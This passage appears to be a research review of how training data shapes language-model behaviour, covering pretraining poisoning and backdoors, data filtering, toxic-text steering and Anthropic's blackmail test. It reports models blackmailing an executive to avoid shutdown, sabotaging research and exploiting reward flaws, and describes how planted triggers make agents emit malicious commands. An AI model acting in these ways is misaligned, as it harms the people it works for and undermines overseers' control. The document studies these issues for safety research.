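As a control, Hu and colleagues trained one model of each size without poison, and none of these wrote the malicious command, with or without the trigger. After post-training, the poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06% of tries when the trigger was absent. They did as well as the unpoisoned models on ordinary tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

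The 32-try figure helps in judging the threat from an attacker who can wait for many users to make many requests, while the single-try figure is a better guide to what happens when one person makes one request. If the backdoor had a 10.9% chance of working on every try in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it would almost certainly have worked at least once in 32 tries. The actual figure was 51.9%, so the successes were concentrated in some training runs and some requests.

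Success also depended heavily on the trigger and the style of the planted documents. The largest model's 32-try rate was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters, and 3.2% with the "anthropic" trigger but a different style of planted document.

The dose was also far larger than in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. Here, 0.1% means 100 million planted tokens, in roughly 500,000 short documents. When Hu and colleagues planted only 250 documents, the backdoor did not fire after post-training in any of five runs. Their documents averaged about 200 tokens, against 1,680 for Souly and colleagues, so planting 2,500 is a fairer comparison. At that dose, the backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter model fired on 1.4% of requests in 32 tries, using the rare string.

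These smaller doses were each tested with only one seed, and the results are erratic. One 1.7-billion-parameter model with 50,000 planted documents in 40 billion tokens reached 20.8%, while three models of the same size with about ten times as many documents in 100 billion tokens averaged 4.0%. So it is unclear whether the number of planted documents or their share of the training data matters more for this backdoor. This matters in practice because planting 0.1% of a ten-trillion-token dataset would require 10 billion tokens.

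### A planted preference that faded

Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable after post-training, but a training experiment by Graf and colleagues suggests the opposite. They planted a preference for one company over a rival, using three pairs: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations and safety examples.

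To measure the preference, the researchers gave each model pairs of answers that were identical except that the company names were swapped, and recorded which answer the model considered more probable. They compared each model with an unpoisoned one of the same size. When 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were planted, the favoured company's score rose by 18.6 percentage points in the smallest model and 19.0 in the largest. After fine-tuning, the increase was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest, or about 40% and 14% of the original effect.

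The pattern is less clear at lower doses. When 0.001% of the tokens were planted, the increase after fine-tuning was 1.8 points in the smallest model and 2.3 in the largest. The larger model still kept a smaller fraction of what it had learned, but it did not end up less biased. Each company pair had only 20 test comparisons, so some of these small differences could be noise.

The amount of planted text does not explain why the results of Graf and colleagues differ from those of Hu and colleagues. Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of planted text, whereas Graf and colleagues gave larger models more training text and kept the planted share constant. Their largest model was therefore trained on 20 times as much planted text as their smallest, but still kept less of its effect.

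### Why the results differ

The two experiments differ in the planted behaviour, the style of the planted text, the post-training and how they measure success. Their model sizes overlap only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. Any of these differences could matter, but a likely explanation is that clean data contains a lot of text about Boeing and Airbus and almost none about what an agent should do with a path containing "anthropic".

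Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, give a mathematical reason why this could matter. They study how much poison harms a model's general quality, rather than whether a backdoor works. Their measure of damage is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text:

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of a matching clean model) − 1

In the training runs, Δ was roughly proportional to εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the data and a is usually not a whole number. This is surprising because a simple argument predicts a = 2. A small amount of poison should move the weights by a distance proportional to ε. Near the best weights, the error curves upward like the bottom of a bowl, so it should increase with the square of that distance, and therefore with ε².

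To explain the difference, Halder and colleagues analyse a simplified learner. Each training example gives information about only one of many features, and a few clean examples are extreme but informative. The learner caps each example's influence at a threshold τ. A higher threshold preserves more of the information in those few examples but also lets a planted example do more harm.

If each feature has only a few clean examples, a planted example can overwhelm them and shift the learner's estimate by about τ, a squared error of τ². Only a share of features proportional to ε receives a planted example, so the total damage is about ετ². Limiting the clean examples also causes an error of about τ^(−q), where a higher q means that extreme examples are rarer. The best threshold τ balances the two errors, and the remaining damage is proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).

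When each feature has many clean examples, they dilute the poison, so each estimate shifts by only about ετ, for a squared error of (ετ)². The best threshold then leaves damage proportional to ε to the power 2 − 2/q. When q is 2, this exponent is 1, compared with 1/2 when clean examples are few. Reducing the poison by a factor of 100 would reduce the damage by a factor of 100 with many clean examples but only 10 with few, so small doses remain relatively harmful where clean data is scarce.

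A backdoor with an unusual trigger looks like the case with few clean examples, and a preference between two famous companies looks like the case with many. But this is an extrapolation, since the theory doesn't cover post-training and doesn't predict that larger models should keep more of a backdoor or less of a preference. It also fits poorly with an earlier result from Zhang, Rando and colleagues, who found that planted product preferences survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size.

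*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) analyses how a small step of clean fine-tuning affects an existing backdoor. To a first approximation, the result depends on how strong the backdoor was at the start and whether the step changes the weights in a direction that weakens it. Clean training unrelated to the backdoor may leave it nearly intact.

The experiments mostly fit this account. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor in examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples (2%) made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time. Later clean training on people's preferences for harmless answers deactivated the backdoor. Hu and colleagues used safety preferences from the same source, but their backdoor barely changed, going from 92.0% to 91.3% in the largest model. Examples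 of harmless answers are directly relevant to a backdoor that switches off refusals, but hardly relevant to one that reacts to a file path. This may also be why, of the four backdoors that Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted, only the harmful-request one did not survive.

Larger models may be better both at retaining a rare association, which would help a backdoor survive, and at learning from post-training, which would help clean training remove a preference. A good test, which none of these experiments ran, would be to plant both behaviours in the same models, at several sizes, and give them all the same post-training.

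Adding clean data can even make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3-4b-it, a small model from Google, to answer in German when the user's name was Michael. Without clean examples, in which the user had another name or none, the model never did so. With the largest number of clean examples, it did so 98.7% of the time. The clean examples probably helped by showing the model that the switch to German depended on the name. The experiment used fine-tuning and a deliberately matched set of clean examples, so the result may not apply to a web crawl, but it is a reason to doubt that dilution always protects a model.

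### False medical claims

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted false medical information, so their experiment is the closest of these to the everyday worry about errors on the web. They trained one ordinary model and six poisoned ones, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on 31.4 billion tokens. False medical articles made up 0.5% or 1.0% of the poisoned models' training text. They then read hundreds of passages written by the poisoned and ordinary models and judged whether they could harm a patient. They also trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens.

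According to NYU Langone, the New York University medical centre where the researchers worked, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. In a dataset of 104.7 billion tokens, that would be about a million tokens, or roughly 1,700 articles of the average length the researchers used. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the corrupted models still did just as well on standard tests.

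This attack needs no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asks about the topic. It is also stronger evidence about ordinary errors than a backdoor is, because a deliberate falsehood has the same effect in training as an honest mistake in the same words. If enough sincere but mistaken people published similar articles on the web, a model would presumably learn the same false claims.

But ordinary errors are usually less concentrated than planted ones. Alber and colleagues generated thousands of false articles about each medical term they chose. Honest mistakes are more likely to contradict each other, and accurate pages may outnumber them. In the Pile, a public dataset the researchers examined, most mentions of medical concepts came from PubMed, a database of medical research, although Common Crawl also supplied a significant number. Similarly, Carlini and colleagues note that image models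 cope well with large amounts of random mislabelling but can learn a specific mistake from a tiny amount of deliberate mislabelling. The medical result is therefore most worrying for topics on which one false claim is common and corrections are rare.

### From planted weaknesses to ordinary ones

All of these training experiments added the poison after the usual filtering, so their success rates apply to poison that has already got through. Graf and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Zhang, Rando and colleagues mixed it into datasets that others had already curated. Souly and colleagues placed it directly in the training data, and Alber and colleagues inserted it during training. Graf and colleagues separately estimated that about 4% of comments survive curation. If planted documents survived at the same rate, an attacker would need to place around 12 million of them on crawled pages to get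 500,000 into the training set. Gibberish would probably survive less often than ordinary prose, and Zhang, Rando and colleagues expect planted preferences to pass most filters.

Within that limit, there is very strong evidence that bad data can be enough to create a specific weakness. Few other claims about the causes of AI failures are as well supported. The researchers chose what to plant, predicted its effect, and compared the result with models trained without it.

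The experiments provide much less support for the claim that ordinary weaknesses arise in the same way. The unpoisoned models never ran the attacker's command, but Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed that they did reveal private prompts when someone used a hand-written attack. For the smallest model, this attack worked slightly better than the planted backdoor. A model can therefore leak its prompt even if nobody has planted text in its training data. The unpoisoned models had still learned from web text, so the result doesn't rule out some other fault in that data.

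In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor required planted text, but model size and chance also had a large effect on how often it fired. All the models received the same dose of planted text, yet the 32-try success rate ranged from 13.1% to 92.7% depending on model size. Among the 1.7-billion-parameter models, it ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% depending on the random seed.

Part of the problem is arguably the way models learn, since 250 documents can be enough to change one. Training reinforces any cue that helps prediction, so a model can pick up a pattern that appears in very few documents and makes no sense as a rule for behaviour. Developers could try to make models less sensitive to rare patterns, but the theory by Halder and colleagues suggests that limiting the influence of planted examples also discards information from rare genuine ones. A model that ignored anything found in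 only 250 documents would be much harder to poison, but it would also learn much less about uncommon diseases and obscure software.

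## What filtering or degrading the training text changes

If harmful web text makes models easy to manipulate, models trained without it should be harder to manipulate. Researchers have tested this by training similar models on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same text. Others have added abuse, trivia or random errors to the training text. Most of these models are small by current standards, with between 124 million and 8 billion parameters, because many comparisons require training each model from scratch.

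### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

The clearest success for filtering comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted to build open models, which anyone can download and modify, that would be little help in making a biological weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, mostly from the web. Their stronger filter deleted every document containing at least two technical biology terms from a list. This removed 8.4% of documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.4% from the final part. They repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model got the same amount of training.

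The researchers tested the models with harmless questions on related biology. They dropped about a third of the questions because three other models could pick the right answer without seeing the question. On the remaining four-option questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the strongly filtered one 34.7%; guessing would score 25%. General ability barely changed. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, the unfiltered model scored 45.7% and a model with a slightly weaker filter scored 44.7%.

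Filtering had a larger advantage when the researchers tried to put the knowledge back. Fine-tuning a model on a forbidden subject can usually undo post-training safeguards within a few hundred steps. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of the best post-training safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models. This makes sense if post-training suppresses knowledge a model still has, whereas a filtered model has to learn it from scratch.

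Filtering gave no protection when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so an agent with access to a search engine could get around the filter. Adding a post-training safeguard helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

### Filtering out harmful text in general

The results are much less encouraging when the filter targets harmful text of every kind. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored 600 billion tokens of text for harmfulness, from 0 (safe) to 5, and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of it. They gave all the models the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and then fine-tuned them on school maths problems, because even harmless fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals. The table shows how often the models complied with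 harmful requests afterwards.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Safest documents only | 43.8% |
| Safest documents, plus rewritten versions of moderately harmful ones | 33.6% |
| The same, plus conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles explaining why such requests are wrong | 20.0% |

Keeping only the safest documents made the model slightly easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text can't learn how to respond to it. All the improvement in safety came from text they added. They used a language model to rewrite moderately harmful documents to explain their context and risks, and to turn the worst documents into refusals and articles.

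These additions are examples of the behaviour that the test rewards. The results are good evidence that such examples help, but weaker evidence that the raw web text caused the problem. If harmful text had been the main cause, removing it should have helped on its own.

The five-point rise from filtering alone could be due to chance variation in training, but two other tests had results in the same direction. O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on an unfiltered and a filtered model from the same project. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful examples, and it was substantially more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of an assistant complying. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared four models before post-training and found that the one trained only on safe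 text was the least safe. Neither test was fully independent, because one used models from the original project and the other came from an overlapping team that used the same datasets and model size.

### Knowledge and tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues explain the contrast by distinguishing knowledge from tendencies. Knowing how to modify a virus requires precise facts that only a small subset of documents contains. If a filter removes those documents, the model can't infer the facts from the rest of its training text. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request requires no rare information. A model can learn such a tendency from all kinds of ordinary text, or from a few examples in a prompt, so removing a small set of documents would not prevent it. Text about AI systems may be an exception, since it describes how an assistant behaves.

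The researchers present this as a hypothesis, and their evidence is a comparison of two projects with different filters, model sizes and post-training. A better test would apply both filters to the same models. Still, unlike the idea that models need to see bad text to resist it, the hypothesis explains why filtering can work so well in one case and fail in the other.

A model can learn a fact that was filtered out of its training text if the remaining text implies it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Safe Data* with an invented world of drugs and their effects. They trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens describing this world. They defined harmful text as statements that start from an injury and name a drug that causes it, such as "heart failure can be caused by drug B". They classified the same fact in the other direction, "drug B leads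 to heart failure", as safe because patients need to know about side effects.

Models trained on text with every harmful statement removed still gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time when the attacker supplied the opening of the answer, and 43.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. The models had evidently learned to reverse the safe statements. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings gave higher rates, 43.0% and 62.0%, presumably because the warnings still linked the drug to the injury. Removing every mention of an unsafe effect brought both rates close to zero, but reduced accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

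This comes close to refuting the claim that a model trained on clean data can't be manipulated. It does refute the claim if "clean" means free of harmful statements. A sceptic could reply that the side-effect statements were the real fault, but that would mean classing accurate drug warnings as bad data.

### Labelling harmful text and choosing when to start

Developers can also keep harmful text and label it. Maini and colleagues inserted a marker at random points in harmful passages. As the trained model wrote an answer, their software repeatedly discarded the half of the possible continuations that were most likely, by the model's probabilities, to lead to the marker. Together with the rewritten text, this reduced the attack success rate after maths fine-tuning to 8.4%. The rate was about 30% when the marker was introduced only in post-training, so labelling the text throughout pretraining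 seems to have helped.

Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues later tampered with models from each stage of this project (*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, 2025). They found that models trained with several of the measures kept refusing more reliably than those trained with filtering or rewriting alone.

Sam and colleagues varied when these measures began. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, introducing the rewritten text and refusals immediately, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until then, the models saw only safe text. When the models generated text in the ordinary way, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest results before post-training. When the software used the markers to choose among continuations, starting immediately was best. Models that started later also saw less of the added text, so the experiment doesn't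 fully separate timing from quantity.

The safe-only filter seems to have removed a good deal of useful information along with the harmful text. When the same models were tested on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the one trained only on safe text got 6.0% of questions right, while the one that had the rewritten text from the beginning got 12.7%. Both scores are poor, and the models' averages over seven tests were much closer, at 36.1% and 37.2%.

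These methods may not hold up well against a determined attacker. Li, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the model from *Safety Pretraining* and an ordinary model on harmful examples, and the attack success rate rose above 75% for both. Their own method inserts a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after every passage of up to about 100 words. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way on 100 billion tokens, and the same kind of attack succeeded 7% of the time when the developer controlled the fine-tuning and the format of the prompts. Without that control, as with an open model, the rate was 79.5%. The filtered biology models resisted a similar attack without such control, which is further reason to think that knowledge and tendencies need different defences.

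### Adding toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added toxic text to the training data. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4, the filtered crawl, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%, while the amount of C4 stayed the same. They trained models on each mixture with two random seeds.

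They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which finds the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity away from it as the model writes. The table shows how toxic the models' output was on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, as scored from 0 to 100 by an automatic rater.

| Correction | C4 only | With 10% 4chan text |
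|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Post-training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on 4chan text made the model more toxic before any correction, as the data explanation predicts, but every correction then worked better. Weak steering gives the fairest comparison because it reduced both models' general ability to predict text by small and almost equal amounts. Strong steering reduced that ability noticeably more in the model trained on 4chan.

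The proposed reason is that toxic text gives the model a cleaner internal representation of toxicity. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts have to overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ is a direction of length 1 that represents concept i. Entanglement is 0 if this direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. When a concept is rare in the training text, its direction may overlap heavily with those of unrelated concepts. If toxicity is rare, pushing the model away from it could therefore disturb those concepts too.

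The researchers demonstrated this in a tiny network that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. As they made a rare pattern more common in the training data, its entanglement dropped sharply. Their evidence from the larger models is less direct. They trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from the activity of individual parts of each network. On average, the classifiers were only about one percentage point more accurate in a model trained with 25% 4chan text than in one trained on C4 alone. However, the 4chan model had more parts where the classifiers were unusually accurate, and steering acts only on the 30 parts where they are most accurate. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured the entanglement of toxicity itself in a realistic model.

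Toxicity after steering was lowest with about 10% 4chan text. It rose with larger shares, but stayed below that of the steered model trained only on C4. Perhaps the representation stops improving while the model's tendency to write toxic text keeps growing, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The best share would probably differ for a larger model or another kind of harm.

Adding a large amount of 4chan text to the training data had little effect on jailbreaks. Without steering, an automated jailbreak succeeded on 80% of 200 harmful requests with the C4-only model and 82% with the 10% model. High rates are to be expected because these models had no training in refusing requests. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%, a difference of 15 requests that could well be chance.

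### Junk posts and random errors

Two experiments on degraded text measured quite different things, though their results seem to contradict each other. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, a small amount of junk made models worse at reasoning. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) found that a language model could still learn when half of its training tokens were wrong.

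| | Junk posts | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four existing assistants, 0.5 to 8 billion parameters | GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained from scratch |
| Degraded text | 1.22 million tokens of short, popular posts | Random wrong tokens added to about 9 billion tokens of ordinary text |
| Comparison | The same amount of long posts that nobody had liked or shared | The same amount of correct text without the errors |
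| Main measures | Reasoning, use of long documents, compliance with harmful requests | Error in predicting clean text |

Peng and Jin found that prediction error rose from 2.87 to 3.59 when half the tokens were wrong, an increase they call modest. In terms of perplexity, it is a rise from about 18 to 36 (e^2.87 to e^3.59), so clean text was about twice as unpredictable to the model. The model had clearly still learned a lot of language, but the damage was not trivial.

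Random errors do limited harm because each one pushes the weights in a different direction. Over many examples, these pushes largely cancel out, while the correct tokens keep pushing the same way. In support of this explanation, training with half the tokens wrong failed until the researchers averaged over 12 times as many examples before each update.

Tolerance for wrong labels depends on the task. When Peng and Jin mislabeled half of the images used to train an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the share of its pictures that matched the requested label fell from 94% to 41%. An image classifier trained on the full ImageNet dataset lost no accuracy with the same share of wrong labels.

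The junk posts were not random, and many may have been true. Llama 3 8B, the model tested most thoroughly, scored 57.2% on science questions after training on the junk posts and 72.1% after training on the long ones. Its score for using long documents was 71.0 after the junk and 89.7 after the long posts. The effect was much smaller for Qwen2.5 7B, a model of similar size, which scored 83.5% on the science questions after the junk and 88.0% after the long posts.

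After training on the junk, Llama gave no reasoning on 84% of the science questions it got wrong. It may have learned to write short answers from the very short posts it was trained on. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when the researchers separated the effects of popularity and shortness, popularity lowered the science score more.

The evidence on safety is weaker. On a scale where higher means more willing to help with harmful requests, Llama scored 61.4 before the extra training, 68.0 after the long posts and 88.8 after the short, popular ones that counted as junk. But when the researchers used a language model to sort posts by quality, with clickbait and conspiracy theories counting as junk, Llama scored 84.4 after the junk and 83.8 after the good posts. Most of the harm in that comparison came from training a finished assistant on posts of any quality, and the result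 is weak evidence of how such posts affect ordinary pretraining. Qwen's score also hardly differed between the short, popular posts and the long ones.

Whether errors follow a pattern seems to matter more than how many there are. Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, fine-tuned 23 models with up to 4 billion parameters on about 11,000 questions and answers. When 25% of the answers were spelled backwards, nearly all the models' output came out backwards, and accuracy was close to zero even after the researchers reversed it. When they swapped answers between questions at random, accuracy declined only gradually as the share of swapped answers rose. Models also learned to give systematically false answers, and larger models did so more readily. Backwards spelling is an extreme case because it is consistent and also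 breaks up the tokens, but the false answers were fluent text.

Even text falsified on purpose can fail to mislead a model. O'Brien and colleagues added fabricated biology documents to the final part of pretraining, hoping that their models would learn false facts in place of dangerous ones. This was not clearly better than filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. They suspect that the documents, which a language model had altered one at a time, didn't form a consistent set of false claims. The false medical articles planted by Alber and colleagues were more concentrated on particular topics, which may be why they did more harm.

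### Which kinds of bad data matter

These experiments are much more relevant to manipulability than to brittleness, because none was designed to measure whether cleaner text makes a model less sensitive to the wording or layout of a question.

These results weaken the case that scattered errors are a major cause of failure, at least in language models with plenty of correct text to learn from. Errors that repeat the same pattern are more dangerous, as the poisoning experiments also suggest.

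Whether filtering out harmful content helps depends on what the developer wants to prevent. Removing dangerous knowledge limits what an attacker can get from a model but does little to make the model harder to steer. Removing abusive or otherwise harmful text more broadly has not made models more resistant to manipulation and may have made them slightly less resistant. Toxic training text does make a model's uncorrected output more toxic, so the data explanation holds for toxicity.

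Of the possible explanations for brittleness, narrow coverage in the training data has the most support. Models trained only on safe text lacked examples of how to handle harmful requests, and adding such examples helped more than removing bad ones. Filtering documents one at a time can't add examples that the whole collection lacks.

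## Text about AI systems and how models behave

The web contains a lot of text about AI, much of it science fiction, news and debate about machines that turn on people. A language model could learn from this text how an AI is supposed to behave, and then behave that way as an assistant. In May 2026, Anthropic blamed such text for one of the best-known failures of its Claude models.

### The blackmail test

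In a safety test that Anthropic published in 2025, a model had access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. The rate was also 96% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

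The testers designed the scenario to put the model under pressure. According to Fortune (2025), its only real options were to accept being replaced or attempt blackmail. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying the point was to have "visceral" results to describe to policymakers. Anthropic says it has not seen this behaviour in real use. The 96% figure therefore does not indicate how often models blackmail people, but comparing versions of a model on the same test can still show what affects the behaviour.

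The similar results across companies suggest a common cause. Web text is one candidate, since all these models learned from it. But the companies probably also had similar gaps in their safety training, and every model faced the same contrived plot.

### Three hypotheses

Anthropic wrote on X that the source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in ...". Vermes's *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* also quotes the next sentence, in which the company said its post-training "wasn't making it worse — but it also wasn't making it better".

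The technical account is broader. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, started with three hypotheses:

- Safety training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour.
- The behaviour was a side effect of other training, such as training meant to make the model more capable.
- Safety training had gaps, and in situations it didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

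They concluded that the third was largely responsible. In pretraining, a model learns to continue stories about many kinds of characters. Safety training then teaches it how one character, Claude, should behave. But nearly all of Claude 4's safety examples were ordinary conversations without software tools. When the model received an email account and a plot about an affair and a shutdown, it may have continued the prompt as if it were the opening of a drama, in the way stories about AI often go.

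Under this explanation, Anthropic's own training is at fault as well as the web. Vermes accuses the company of blaming the internet to avoid accountability. That is a reasonable criticism of the emphasis on X, but Kutasov and colleagues state plainly that the safety data lacked examples of a model working as an agent.

### What Anthropic's experiments isolate

In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though the rate was still quite high with the name Claude. This is brittleness in the strict sense, because an AI's name should not affect whether it sabotages research. It also suggests that safety training had partly tied good behaviour to the character named Claude. The test doesn't show where the bad behaviour came from.

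A second group of experiments added text before post-training. Kutasov and colleagues took a model that had finished pretraining and trained it further on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. After the same generic training on conversations, this model misbehaved significantly less than one that had not been trained on the stories. A larger set that combined stories with documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

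Both models had the same later training, so the added text almost certainly caused the improvement. But the comparison model was given no other text in place of the stories, so the experiment can't show whether the text had to be about AI or whether stories about honest people would have worked too. The researchers say they are unsure exactly what the stories need to contain.

A third group changed post-training instead. They measured Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Fine-tuning the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about an AI's role and to oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. The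 assistant still resisted in these responses, but was more likely to discuss its values and ethics. Training on the best set of them reduced the rate to about 3%. Since the scenarios and final choices were alike in both kinds of training data, the difference probably comes from the reasoning in the responses.

This is some evidence against the simplest version of the third hypothesis. If the model had only lacked examples of such situations, 10,000 of them should have largely solved the problem. In the most efficient dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, which doesn't resemble the test at all. Training on 3 million tokens of this data brought the rate down to about 1%, as low as 85 million tokens of the best temptation examples did. Claude had rewritten the advice to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step the rate was 19%. The model seems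 to have lacked general principles that it could apply to new situations, more than examples of particular ones.

There is also some direct evidence that narrow coverage contributed. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools and more varied background instructions to training tasks built around harmful requests. They left the requests unchanged, and the tools were never useful. Models trained on a mixture that included the modified tasks improved somewhat faster on the misbehaviour tests.

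The evidence against the other two hypotheses is mixed. The researchers gave several versions of a smaller model further training that rewarded harmless behaviour. Misbehaviour declined even in the ordinary version, and the versions that started out better stayed better. This is fairly good evidence that the safety rewards weren't encouraging blackmail. It is much weaker evidence about the side effects of other training, because the experiment left most of it out. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, doesn't list that hypothesis separately.

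*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises an earlier Anthropic experiment that shows why the omission matters. A model that had learned to exploit flaws in its rewards misbehaved broadly. Standard safety training made it behave well in conversations but not when it worked as an agent. A gap in safety training can therefore preserve bad behaviour from reward training as easily as bad behaviour learned from the web.

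### Does the evidence point to stories about evil AI?

None of these experiments removed text about evil AI from pretraining, so none tested Anthropic's claim on X directly. Simon Lermen makes this objection in *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, where "hyperstition" means the idea that writing about misbehaving AI helps to bring it about. Lermen accepts that models learn to imitate characters in pretraining, but offers two other possible explanations for the results. The model might have copied the many stories in which people blackmail each other, taking the role of a disgruntled employee. Or reward training might have given it a weak tendency to seek power. In either case, training on many stories about good AIs could have overridden the tendency.

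One reply to Lermen is that the best fix for a failure need not reveal its cause. Post-training on ethical advice may work better than positive stories even if the blackmail came from pretraining. The stories still provide some evidence for that origin, because they show that text resembling pretraining data can change behaviour even after ordinary post-training. This reply seems right, and the experiments make pretraining a likely source of the blackmail, but they don't show that stories about evil AI in particular caused it. The test's own plot is another possible cause, since a detail like the affair usually appears in fiction because a character will use it.

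Anthropic designed the test, trained the models and reported the results, and it benefits if people believe that the fault began elsewhere and that the company has fixed it. However, it published some unflattering results, including that its first attempt at a fix worked poorly.

The claim that the problem is fixed is less certain than the experimental results. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios much like the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. News outlets covered the blackmail test widely, so newer models may also recognise it from their pretraining data. The models in the experiments had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the test, which makes those results more trustworthy. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer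 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) describes four other failures in leading models working as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Models pretrained on different text about AI

Anthropic's work doesn't include an experiment that changes what a model reads about AI during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) ran one on a smaller scale, comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first had ordinary web data. For the second, a keyword filter that flagged about 9% of documents removed text about AI. The other two had ordinary data plus computer-generated documents, about 1% of the total, showing AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

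Each test question gave the models a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The researchers had written documents to match 2,671 of the questions, and held out another 1,503 that had no matching documents. They averaged the results over eight versions of the prompt, half of them with the options in reverse order. They also gave all four models the same post-training and tested them again, this time with a prompt describing the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action.

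| Pretraining data | Main questions | Held-out questions | Main questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary plus negative documents | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary plus positive documents | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The drop from 45% to 31% is the best evidence so far that ordinary web text about AI makes models behave worse. However, the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, so the result doesn't show which kind of text was responsible. A model that answered at random or always chose the first option would score 50%, because the researchers reversed the order of the options half the time. The ordinary model favoured options by position more than the others did, so part of its 45% may reflect confusion rather than a preference for bad behaviour.

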